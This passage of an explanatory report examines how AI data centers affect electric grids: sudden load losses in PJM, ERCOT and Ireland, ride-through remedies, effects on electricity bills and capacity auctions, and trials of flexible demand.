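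The surplus power flowed into neighboring systems, and PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in half a minute. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, and operators switched on reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

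McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM found no significant effect on reliability, but the loss of load could have been larger. The two clusters of data centers involved together draw at most about 6,400 megawatts, so at least 59% of their load disconnected, and developers are still expanding both.

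The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has recorded at least 26 sudden losses of large loads since 2023, according to the Miami Herald. Data centers did not cause all of the state's events. The list ERCOT presented at a February conference held by NERC (2026) included three that each involved a single industrial customer with electronically controlled motors. ERCOT also simulated faults on its future network, including about 20 gigawatts of large customers that want to connect, and found four groups of customers that could each cut their demand by more than 5 gigawatts under certain conditions.

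Ireland has the same problem. *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025), by the grid operators EirGrid (Republic of Ireland) and SONI (Northern Ireland), proposes changes to their technical rules. The Irish, Texan and Virginian grids differ greatly in size and design, which suggests that the problem comes from how companies build and protect data centers.

### When load rises and falls by the second

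A data center that stays connected can also make the grid less reliable by changing its load quickly. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so their power demand rises and falls together. If a 500-megawatt campus drops to 300 megawatts during each exchange and repeats the cycle every two seconds, the grid has to absorb a 200-megawatt swing 43,200 times a day.

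Chatterjee (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives the frequencies of these swings in power demand as 0.1–1 hertz and 5–59 hertz. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally speed up and slow down against one another at rates similar to the lower range. A load that changes in time with this motion can amplify it, and lines far from the data center may then carry large surges of power. The higher range includes rates at which the long shafts of turbines twist back and forth. Enough repeated twisting can crack the metal, even if no single swing is large.

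Data centers may also lower the quality of their neighbors' electricity. Fast changes in load make the voltage fluctuate, which makes lights flicker. The electronics that convert power for servers can distort the smooth wave of the grid's current. This distortion, known as harmonics, heats motors and transformers and shortens their lives.

There is less public evidence about oscillations than about sudden losses. A report by ESIG documents both and traces some oscillations to backup power equipment, so AI training is not the only source. In July 2025, power on one line in Dominion's territory swung by 10–15 megawatts after a nearby line went out of service. Engineers then had to work out whether the grid had become unstable or data centers were just varying their load. They cannot tell this from ordinary meters, which may record only one average every 15 minutes.

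### What the remedies cost

Ride-through, a data center's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, directly addresses sudden losses of load. Engineers can widen the range of voltages that a site accepts and stop its controls from locking it off the grid after three voltage dips. They can also make the load return promptly but gradually after a fault, since thousands of megawatts reconnecting at once would cause another disturbance. Recent equipment may need only new settings and tests, while older sites may need new power supplies or cooling controls.

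A setting that keeps the data center connected also exposes the owner's expensive chips to more grid disturbances, while other customers get most of the benefit. An owner who thinks only of the servers therefore has good reason to disconnect early.

Batteries can reduce this conflict by supplying the building during a dip while the site keeps drawing power from the grid. They can also absorb the swings in power demand during a training run. For the 500-megawatt campus, a battery that can deliver 200 megawatts for an hour would cost $40 million at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. A campus of that size costs well over $10 billion with its chips, so the battery would add less than half a percent to the cost.

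Another way to smooth the load is for software to give the chips pointless calculations during each pause. If the pauses take up half the time, this wastes an average of 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $44 million a year, more than the assumed price of the battery. An operator could also limit how fast the load rises or falls between jobs, though this would leave some chips idle for a few minutes.

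Utilities can install their own equipment to steady the voltage, but someone has to decide who pays for it. Another option is to limit how much vulnerable load may run in one area. EirGrid has worked within such limits, and its *Fault Ride Through Issue Update and Assessment of Alternative Solutions* (2026) compares alternatives. These limits protect the grid without new equipment, but make it less able to serve customers who want to connect.

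All of these choices depend on accurate models. Before a site connects, planners simulate faults to check whether it will stay on. This requires knowing the site's protection settings and how its power supplies and cooling behave. ESIG recommends collecting this information for every connection, measuring each facility with high-resolution meters, and agreeing on protection settings early. The meters are cheap compared with a data center, but companies may be more reluctant to disclose designs they regard as confidential. According to Wilson, some data center developers already work with grid operators in EPRI's DCFlex, which both groups help to fund.

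### Are these problems manageable?

Many engineers compare sudden losses of load to an earlier problem with wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their electronics had similarly sensitive settings. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu drew this comparison after the July 2026 event and said that data centers were disconnecting too early. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that Texas has already shown how to address the problem, because the first facilities built to its new standard are about to open. However, Cooper runs a battery company that would gain from such standards, and the Texas facilities have not yet been through a real fault.

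The record supports the technical part of this view. The grid stayed stable in all three Virginia events, and in 2026 PJM restored balance in less than a third of the time allowed. The remedies exist, and the rough figures above suggest that a new campus can afford them.

It is less certain that companies will apply them in time. NERC had explained the 2024 event well before July 2026, but too few settings had changed by then to prevent a fault of the same kind from removing two and a half times as much load. NERC and PJM sent proposed requirements to FERC in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but NERC does not expect to set minimum ride-through levels until 2027. Requirements for new connections also would not cover the thousands of megawatts of data centers already operating in Virginia unless regulators extend them to existing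 sites.

ESIG compares the situation with data centers to the 2003 blackout in North America. Power plant owners had chosen protection settings that made sense for each machine, but together those settings disconnected a huge amount of generation and helped the failure spread. Data center owners can repeat the mistake even if each acts sensibly.

Delay is riskiest in Texas because its grid is much smaller than the eastern grid. The July 2026 loss was 3.8% of PJM's load at the time, and the rest of the eastern grid helped absorb it. A loss of 5,000 megawatts in Texas would be about 6% of ERCOT's record demand, and a larger share of demand on a mild night.

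## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills?

Many households expect their own bills to help pay for the power plants and lines that data centers need. EPRI argues, in a paper on the APEX site, that new demand can make electricity cheaper for everyone. Retail prices up to 2024 mostly support EPRI's view for the country as a whole, but data centers have since added billions of dollars a year to the cost of wholesale power in PJM.

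### When new load lowers the average price

A utility has to maintain its lines and substations however much electricity it sells. A data center that uses spare equipment pays part of those costs and leaves less for everyone else to pay. If the utility has to build a lot to serve the data center, the new costs can exceed what the data center pays.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so it charges an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 terawatt-hours a year:

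| Added yearly cost | Total yearly cost | Average price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $1.15 billion | about $96 |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | $100 |
| $300 million | $1.3 billion | about $108 |

The utility breaks even at $200 million because that is $100 per extra megawatt-hour, the same as the old average. The average price falls if a new load costs less than average to serve and rises if it costs more.

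EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) applies this test to data centers. They have an advantage over most customers because their demand is steady, so they buy more electricity for each megawatt of equipment the utility provides. The average load on the US power system is about 55% of its peak, while planners usually assume 70–90% for a data center. EPRI warns that the advantage can disappear where the grid has no spare capacity, since even a steady load may then need new plants and lines that cost more than the existing ones.

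The average price also doesn't show how a utility divides its costs among customers. In the $150 million case, suppose the data center negotiates a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, or $120 million a year. The other customers cover the remaining $1.03 billion, so their price rises to $103 even though the overall average falls to $96. In the $300 million case, a data center that pays $150 per megawatt-hour covers its whole cost and leaves everyone else at $100. Regulators can therefore protect households when a data center is expensive to serve, but they can also fail to pass on the savings when it is not.

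EPRI's *How Power System Trends Impact Affordability* (Blanford 2026) also modeled the cost of adding 1 or 5 gigawatts of load to a 23-gigawatt system based on the southern part of PJM. The added generation cost less per megawatt-hour than the existing system, even when gas turbines cost $500 per kilowatt more. Costs fell further if data centers reduced their demand at the peak.

That model covers generation only. For transmission, Blanford calculates that 1 gigawatt of data centers paying the average charge of 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour would contribute about $136 million a year, enough to support 200–400 miles of line. That amount implies that the data centers run at 91% of capacity on average. At 70%, they would contribute about $104 million.

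Other modelers make less favorable assumptions. The consultancy Brattle assumed that a utility earning the national average of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour would not recover the full cost of serving new load, Latitude Media reported. In that case, rates rose by 1.4%. The disagreement is about the cost of future power plants and power lines, so it can be resolved only partly by looking at past prices.

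### What happened to retail prices

Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024. States where load grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and some had decreases. EPRI reports that a 10% increase in load was associated with an inflation-adjusted price drop of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The link was weaker for household prices than for the average price across all customers.

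This correlation doesn't show that load growth lowered prices. Developers look for places where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so low prices may have attracted the data centers. Much of the recent increase in bills has causes other than data centers. Utilities in many states have spent heavily on refurbishing old lines, and California's average price rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfires.

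In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), two of whom work at EPRI, tried to determine whether data centers cause changes in electricity prices. They needed something that draws data centers to a state but doesn't otherwise affect its electricity prices, and chose the length of interstate highway in a 1947 federal plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways. The researchers argue that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the old highway plan should affect today's prices only through data centers.

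They studied data from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that a doubling of a state's data center capacity lowers household prices by 3.5%. This slightly misreads their own equation, which measures capacity on a scale close to a logarithm. A doubling is 0.69 on that scale, so the estimate implies a smaller fall:

0.035 × 0.69 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

With the same adjustment, their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 8%. They also estimate that data centers lowered the average household's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but that figure uses the effect for the full ten years. The effect they found for 2019–2024 alone is half as large.

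The study's method is a bigger concern than its arithmetic. In the main version, highway length only weakly predicts data center capacity, although a test designed for this problem still ruled out a price increase. Because the 1947 highway plan never changes, the researchers could not adjust for every lasting difference between states and instead compared states within the same region. A state with long highways for its population might also have cheap land for power plants, for instance. When the researchers followed each state over time without using the highways, the effect was less than a tenth as large.

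Watten and colleagues give good evidence that data centers did not raise average household prices across the country up to 2024. Their evidence that data centers substantially lowered prices is much weaker. In Virginia, where data centers use a larger share of the electricity than in any other state, household prices rose by about the national average.

The county-level evidence is less favorable. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in some US counties after the first data center arrived. E3 also reports that recent Berkeley Lab work found that the favorable pattern between states does not hold in PJM.

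Construction delays could explain some of these differences, because cheap new power plants can't lower prices until they are built. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which uses county data from 2010 to 2024, reports a significant "grid construction lag" three years after the first data centers arrive. Watten and colleagues found no immediate effect on prices and suggest that the benefit takes time to appear.

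### What PJM's capacity auctions cost

PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power suppliers to be available in a future year. It forecasts the peak load, adds a reserve margin, and collects offers from power plant owners and from customers willing to cut their demand. All the suppliers it selects receive the same price per megawatt, including those that would have accepted less, unless a local shortage sets a higher price in one area.

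A small shortage can therefore be very expensive. In a hypothetical region, suppliers provide 100,000 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-day, which costs customers about $1.1 billion a year. New data centers need another 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $300. The data centers pay about $0.5 billion a year for their share, but everyone else's annual cost rises to almost $11 billion. Most of the extra money goes to plants that were already running.

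PJM's capacity prices have risen about this sharply. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each year runs from June to May, and the total is the capacity bought multiplied by its price.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
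| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The last three prices are the maximum allowed under a temporary cap and floor that PJM agreed with state governors and FERC. PJM estimates that without these limits the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in the area around Chicago. The total would have been $29.7 billion, so the limits saved $13.3 billion, assuming suppliers would have made the same offers.

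Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks PJM's markets for fair competition, attributes much of the cost to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion (38%) of the latest total and $29.4 billion (46%) of the total across the last four auctions. These estimates include data centers that PJM expects as well as those already running, so customers are paying partly for some that may never open.

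Data centers are not the only cause, as Monitoring Analytics (2026) also points out. The price for 2024/25 was unusually low; it had been $164.77 in 2018/19. Starting in 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates power plants, which reduced the capacity many of them could sell.

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and energy. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, data centers could still have caused much of the increase, because new load raises the price more when an excessive capacity requirement has used up spare supply. Both estimates may count some of the same dollars, so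 adding them would be a mistake.

Customers are paying high prices that are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far they have gotten little new supply in return. In PJM's latest auction, new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought, about 0.4%, and total supply was still 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's state government, explains that investors hesitate because they don't know how much data center load will arrive or how PJM will change its market. PJM also held the auction only 23 months before the supply year, although the usual notice is more than three years.

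### How much of this reaches a bill

Capacity is one part of the wholesale cost of power, alongside the electricity itself and transmission. Monitoring Analytics reports that PJM's total wholesale cost per megawatt-hour was 50.3% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Its breakdown implies that electricity prices accounted for about three fifths of the increase and capacity for about a third.

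Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of the wholesale price from January to July through their effect on the capacity market. If a supplier passed on this cost evenly, a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $110 more annually. This estimate excludes any effect of data centers on electricity prices or transmission costs.

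Large businesses can see the change directly on their bills. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

Some customers are better protected from the auction price than others. PJM (2026) stresses that its $16.4 billion total is not what customers will pay, because utilities with their own power plants or long-term supply contracts do not depend on that price. A utility that owns enough plants both pays and receives the capacity price, and the two largely cancel out if its regulator credits the income to customers. Households whose supplier buys everything on the market do not have this protection.

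### Why state averages and auctions disagree

The state studies can't show whether the recent auctions have raised bills, because they end in 2024 and PJM's first expensive supply year began in June 2025. Data centers also had more spare capacity to draw on in the earlier years, when adding load was cheaper.

The retail price studies and the capacity auctions also cover different costs. Retail prices include the costs of local wires, billing and repairs, which a growing utility can spread over more sales, while auction prices reflect only how scarce power supply is. Blanford puts PJM's recent capacity price at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour of retail sales. Households could pay less for local wires but more overall because of higher capacity prices.

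Regulation also affects how much data centers raise other customers' bills. Where one company owns both the plants and the wires, the state commission generally sets rates that cover the cost of each plant plus a return, so building an expensive new plant doesn't increase what customers pay for the old ones. In PJM's auction, by contrast, a shortage raises the payment to every plant.

The two kinds of evidence can be roughly compared. Data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM capacity costs, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. In Berkeley Lab's data, a 10% increase in load was associated with a price reduction of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If load growth caused that reduction, PJM's load would have to grow by about 17% to offset the added capacity cost. It grew by 2.5% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and at that pace 17% growth would take six or seven years.

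EPRI's researchers recognize this danger. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and Blanford lists PJM's capacity payments as one way load growth can raise costs. But Blanford's slides also include the heading "Data Center Load Growth Has Driven Lower Prices", while *Win-Win Watts* calls the effect ambiguous. An APEX member who read only the slides could draw a more confident conclusion than the research supports.

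### Contracts that make data centers pay

Utilities can protect other customers through a tariff, a published set of prices and conditions that a regulator must approve. A large customer's bill usually includes a charge for each kilowatt-hour and a demand charge based on its highest load in the month. A utility risks building for 500 megawatts when the data center uses only 100. A tariff that sets a minimum of 80% of the planned load would still make the owner pay the demand charge on 400 megawatts.

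Long contracts, exit fees and collateral protect other customers if a data center's owner leaves or goes bankrupt. In early 2025, Georgia's regulator accepted special rules for new customers above 100 megawatts. Their contracts can run for up to 15 years instead of the typical five, and they must make minimum payments and pay for lines as construction progresses. The regulator also reviews each contract.

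Even a 15-year contract may be too short, since power plants and lines can last 30–50 years. If a utility spends $1.5 billion on equipment for one customer and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, half is still unrecovered when the contract ends. We Energies in Wisconsin proposed a tariff under which a customer of 500 megawatts or more that left would have to pay the unrecovered cost of the equipment dedicated to serving it, unless the regulator approved another use for that equipment.

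Utilities argue that well-designed contracts can leave existing customers better off. Northern Indiana Public Service Company plans to supply Amazon with 2.4 gigawatts by 2032, about as much as all its other customers use. A separate affiliate will invest $7 billion in power plants and storage, which should keep those costs off other bills. The utility estimates that its existing customers will receive about $1 billion in credits over 15 years. This forecast depends on Amazon using or paying for the power throughout.

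Louisiana has had a similar dispute over three gas plants that the utility Entergy is building for a Meta data center. Meta guarantees the plants' full annual revenue for 15 years and is paying for a new substation. Environmental groups objected that Entergy had bypassed the proper procedure for proposing the plants and that other customers could end up paying for them. The guarantee covers much of that risk for the first 15 years, but the plants may run for decades longer.

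At least 25 utilities introduced or sought approval for special data center rates in 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media. Most of the country still had no such protection. Tariffs also can't solve PJM's capacity problem, because each one applies only to a single utility's customers. An Ohio tariff can make a local data center pay for its substation, but it doesn't stop data centers in Virginia from raising the capacity price that Ohio households pay.

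### The White House pledge and the dispute over PJM

On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect ratepayers, the customers whose bills cover a utility's costs, from price increases caused by data centers' need for energy and infrastructure. Microsoft had already said in January that it would pay rates high enough to cover the grid investment its data centers require.

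In July, the White House expanded the pledge while Congress worked on bills to write such protections into law (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*). A law could bind companies that have not signed the pledge, but it would leave the capacity auction unchanged if it covered only connection costs and retail rates.

Bowring argues that companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. A company can pay its own capacity bill in full and still raise the price for everyone else. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and sign 15-year contracts. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, likewise asked PJM to keep large new data centers out of the main auction until they bring their own capacity.

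This would protect existing customers well, but PJM would be treating a new data center differently from a new factory that uses just as much power. Because turbines are scarce, some data centers would also have to wait years for their own supply, even though existing plants could have served them in all but the hours when supply is tightest. The case for separation is strongest during a shortage, when each new customer adds the most to other customers' bills. Watten and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, similarly suggest delaying connections or charging data centers the inflated cost of expanding the grid until the shortages ease.

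PJM has proposed to keep the main auction and cover the shortfall with a special purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM told FERC the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers. PJM's board had already warned that it was unclear which customers would pay if states did not set rules in time, Utility Dive reported in May.

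Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's households, and several other consumer advocates protested to FERC that PJM could pass the costs to areas where ordinary customers might end up paying for data centers' power plants. PJM answers that states, which control retail rates, should decide how to divide the costs. But the commitments would last 15 years, and households could be paying for much of that time if their state acts late.

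Doubtful forecasts add to this risk. The office told state regulators that none of the seven Maryland data center projects in the relevant forecast had a formal agreement with a utility, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. Their developers could still leave without paying for the capacity PJM had bought for them.

PJM has scheduled its next main auction, for 2029/30, for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast. PJM usually completes its forecast in February, and the next one will include a new review of large loads. If the auction comes first, customers could pay for load that the review would have excluded. But a delay would give investors even less notice,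 and PJM is trying to return to holding auctions three years ahead.

The 2029/30 auction is also the last of the four that the price cap covers. Unless PJM and FERC extend the cap or supply catches up with demand, data centers could have a much larger effect on bills starting in June 2030.

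## Can data centers cut their demand when the grid is short?

A data center adds little to power shortages or capacity prices if it draws less from the grid in the few hours a year when supply is tightest. Engineers call this ability flexibility and each cut a curtailment.

### How a data center can draw less power

A data center can cut its demand by slowing down or postponing computing. Software can cap the power each chip draws, which slows the chip. It can also run a job on fewer chips, or save the job's progress and pause it. Training a model or processing a large batch of documents can usually wait a few hours. Users' questions need prompt answers, but a company with spare servers elsewhere can send them to another site. This moves the demand to that site, so it helps only if the grid there has power to spare.

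Cooling accounts for 30–40% of a data center's load, according to EPRI's *Inside Flex MOSAIC*, but operators can't turn it down for long. Rahkonen (2026) explains why in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, an analysis for the data center adviser Uptime Institute. In a heat wave the cooling runs near its limit, and reducing it can make the computers slow down or stop within minutes. In cold weather outside air provides most of the cooling, so there is little to switch off. EPRI thinks chilling the building or a store of water in advance could extend the reduction to tens of minutes or more. That would help with a sudden disturbance, but many shortages last several hours.

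Batteries and generators let the computers run at full speed while the site takes less from the grid. The grid operator gets the same relief either way, but neighbors may breathe the generators' exhaust.

### Why a small yearly cut can still mean a shutdown

Suppose a power system can serve 102 gigawatts. Demand peaks at 100 gigawatts and exceeds 97 in only 40 hours a year. If new data centers need a constant 5 gigawatts, the peak rises to 105 and the system falls 3 gigawatts short. But if they can drop by up to 3 gigawatts during those 40 hours, they fit. The most energy they can lose in a year is:

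3 GW × 40 h = 120 GWh

120 GWh ÷ (5 GW × 8,760 h) ≈ 0.27%

The actual loss would be smaller, because only the hour of highest demand requires the full 3-gigawatt cut. In that hour, though, the data centers have to draw 60% less power from the grid. If the system could serve only 100 gigawatts, they would have to draw none at the peak, even though the yearly loss might still be below 1%. A data center that can slow its computing by only a quarter couldn't make either cut without batteries or generators.

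### How much new load could fit

The best-known US estimate comes from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) examined hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each area could meet demand up to its past peak for the season, added a constant new load, and totaled the energy demanded above that limit.

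| Share of yearly energy cut | New load that fits | Hours with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of these cuts are shallow. In the 0.25% case, the new load keeps at least half its power in 73 of the 85 hours. But these figures are averages over nine years, and a year with extreme weather would require more curtailment.

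The study left out the limits of transmission lines and the time that power plants need to start and change their output. It also assumed that the risk of a shortage is greatest when demand is highest, although a grid with a lot of solar power can be shorter of supply after sunset. These simplifications push the estimate up. The study also ignored the reserves that planners hold above past peaks, which pushes the estimate down. Norris and colleagues warned that their results were not an accurate estimate of how much load the system could add, and that the country would still need new plants and lines.

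The figure has sometimes been given without the warning. For example, *Powering Data Centers in a High Growth Era* (Ratnayake, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, simply puts the potential of flexible load at over 100 gigawatts. Ratnayake leads DCFlex, EPRI's program for testing flexibility at data centers. An industry alliance founded in September uses a similar figure.

Six months later, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), two of whom work at EPRI, published a much more cautious estimate in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. They modeled power plants, storage and the lines between 16 US regions hour by hour. They kept generation and storage at 2024 levels and priced each megawatt-hour of curtailment at $100,000, so that the model used it only as a last resort. The model placed the new load wherever it would need the fewest cuts.

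The first 10 gigawatts of data center demand fit without any cuts, mostly in California, Texas and the southern mountain states, where batteries can save their power for the peak hour. At 50 gigawatts, data centers lose less than 0.1% of their yearly energy, and no region needs cuts in more than 20 hours. But in 14 of the 16 regions, they must cut over 90% of their load in at least one hour. At 100 gigawatts, the average region needs cuts in 146 hours of the year, and the longest event in one region lasts 43 hours.

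The two studies' findings are closer than their headline numbers. With 75 gigawatts of new load, Johnson and colleagues find that data centers in the average region would have to cut their demand in 62 hours, and would keep at least half their power in about 80% of those hours. In the Duke study, that share was 86%. Duke's method also implies a complete shutdown in the hour of record demand, because the limit is the old record and any new load would exceed it. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about 50 gigawatts because they consider what a site must be able to do in its worst hour.

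Even 50 gigawatts is an upper bound, since the model leaves out many local constraints and developers don't build where the model places data centers. EPRI's Medium scenario adds 49 gigawatts of data center peak load between 2024 and 2030, almost exactly the practical total. But about 13 gigawatts of that is in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, and the model places less than 4 gigawatts there. Without new power plants, data centers in the region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year.

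Running old plants harder also raises wholesale energy prices. At 75 gigawatts of new load, prices are 4% higher than if companies could build new plants, and at 150 gigawatts they are 28% higher. Carbon emissions per unit of added electricity rise too, mainly because coal plants run more.

The effect on emissions may reverse over a longer period. In a second Duke study, published in 2026, Ross and Ewing modeled data centers that disconnect during the most expensive 1–2% of hours. In their model, this reduced construction of new gas plants by up to 15%, or about 12 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. Ross accepts that emissions could rise at first but expects them to fall later as flexibility makes renewable power more valuable.

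### Finding the headroom in one region

A utility can't determine from national totals whether it can connect a particular site. Santen's *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers* describes EPRI's staged procedure for finding out. Planners start with the usual simulation of resource adequacy. They then model each hour of operation with the limits of individual plants and lines, and model shorter intervals to see whether plants can follow fast changes in load. Finally, they check whether power flows would overload the network near the site.

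Planners run every stage twice, once with data centers that need constant power and once with flexible ones. The difference between the two results is the headroom that flexibility adds. The framework includes individual power lines, which were the Duke study's largest omission, but it takes far more data and work. EPRI published it as a discussion paper, and in May 2026 Manjuré was still recruiting focus groups to refine it.

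*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025), a study of PJM, used transmission data from an unnamed utility to model six hypothetical 500-megawatt data centers on its network. Each would accept cuts to part of its grid supply and have enough capacity of its own to replace it, as Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane* explains. That capacity could be on site or contracted from others. In some cases, this shortened a site's wait for a connection by as much as five years, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*.

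For a developer, the main attraction of flexibility is the earlier start, since the saving on power supply was more modest. Utility Dive reported that each gigawatt of ordinary data center load added $764 million in costs, and that making a fifth of the service interruptible saved $78 million of that.

### What the field trials have shown

EPRI began DCFlex with Google, Meta, NVIDIA and several utilities as founding members. It now has more than 65 members, and EPRI plans to continue testing through 2027. In February 2026 EPRI announced six new demonstration projects in addition to its first three, in Arizona, North Carolina and France:

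- Chicago: controlling the power of AI computing in a simulated production environment.
- Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago: moving load from Virginia to Illinois when the grid is congested.
- Manassas, Virginia: building flexibility into a commercial-scale data center from the start.
- London: responding to a utility's requests a day ahead, an hour ahead or immediately.
- Texas: controlling computing and cooling together.
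- Dallas: running backup generators on diesel made from vegetable oil and comparing their emissions with ordinary diesel.

Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centers' power use, ran the first published trial in Phoenix in May 2025 with EPRI, NVIDIA, Oracle and the utility Salt River Project. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 256 AI chips running a mix of training, fine-tuning and question answering. The team sorted the jobs into four groups by how much of their average speed they could lose over several hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then chose which jobs to slow, pause or move to fewer chips.

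On two days when local demand was peaking, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours. It ramped down and up over 15 minutes and did not draw extra power afterward to catch up on lost work. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, it met every power target and kept every job within its permitted slowdown. The most sensitive jobs, such as answering users in real time, ran as normal.

The trial showed that the method works on real AI chips. It did not show how much a whole data center could cut, because the researchers measured only the chips' power. At 400 watts each, the chips draw at most 102 kilowatts, so a 25% cut saves at most about 26 kilowatts, roughly the power used by 13 electric kettles. The researchers had also measured in advance how each job would respond to a power cap.

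A harder test took place in London in December 2025, when EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests over five days to a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer chips, some without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software did not know when jobs would start or finish. One request replayed the surge in demand when millions of television viewers put the kettle on during a break in a football match. Another copied the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019.

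The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in the lightning test and by 40% within about a minute in other tests. It held reductions of 10–40% for two to ten hours and met all of the more than 200 targets in the requests. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. According to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, the cluster was out of production during the tests, so no paying customer's work was at risk.

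The Virginia trial tested whether a company can move work that can't be delayed to another site. Two identical 60-kilowatt clusters, in Ashburn and Chicago, ran a language model that answered a steady stream of questions. When the researchers capped the chips' power in Ashburn for three hours, a load balancer sent more of the questions to Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, which few people would notice.

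Power use in Chicago rose by only 3.1 kilowatts. A testing tool generated the traffic, although Williams and colleagues call it "live" in their introduction. Both cities are also in PJM's territory. Moving load between them can relieve a crowded line in Virginia, but it would not help much if PJM as a whole were short of power.

Portland General Electric and Emerald AI have since cut an Oregon data center's load by 20% in simulated weather emergencies, Utility Dive reported. Together, the trials are good evidence that AI computing can be flexible in its power use. But the companies that ran the trials would profit from flexible data centers, and Emerald AI's software controlled the load in each trial.

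The trials were also tiny. The data center in Manassas, which NVIDIA and its partners call Aurora, is designed for 96 megawatts, about 740 times the power of the London cluster. EPRI planned to test it in late 2026. At that size, the software has to coordinate thousands of chips with the cooling and electrical equipment, and a mistake would affect the local grid.

Google has gone much further commercially. In March 2026 it announced that its contracts with utilities now included 1 gigawatt of possible demand reductions. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists five of these utilities, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and Entergy Arkansas. Rahkonen points out that Google has not disclosed how long the cuts can last, how much each site must provide or whether it can refuse. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell how much new load a utility could connect because of these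 reductions.

### Flex MOSAIC

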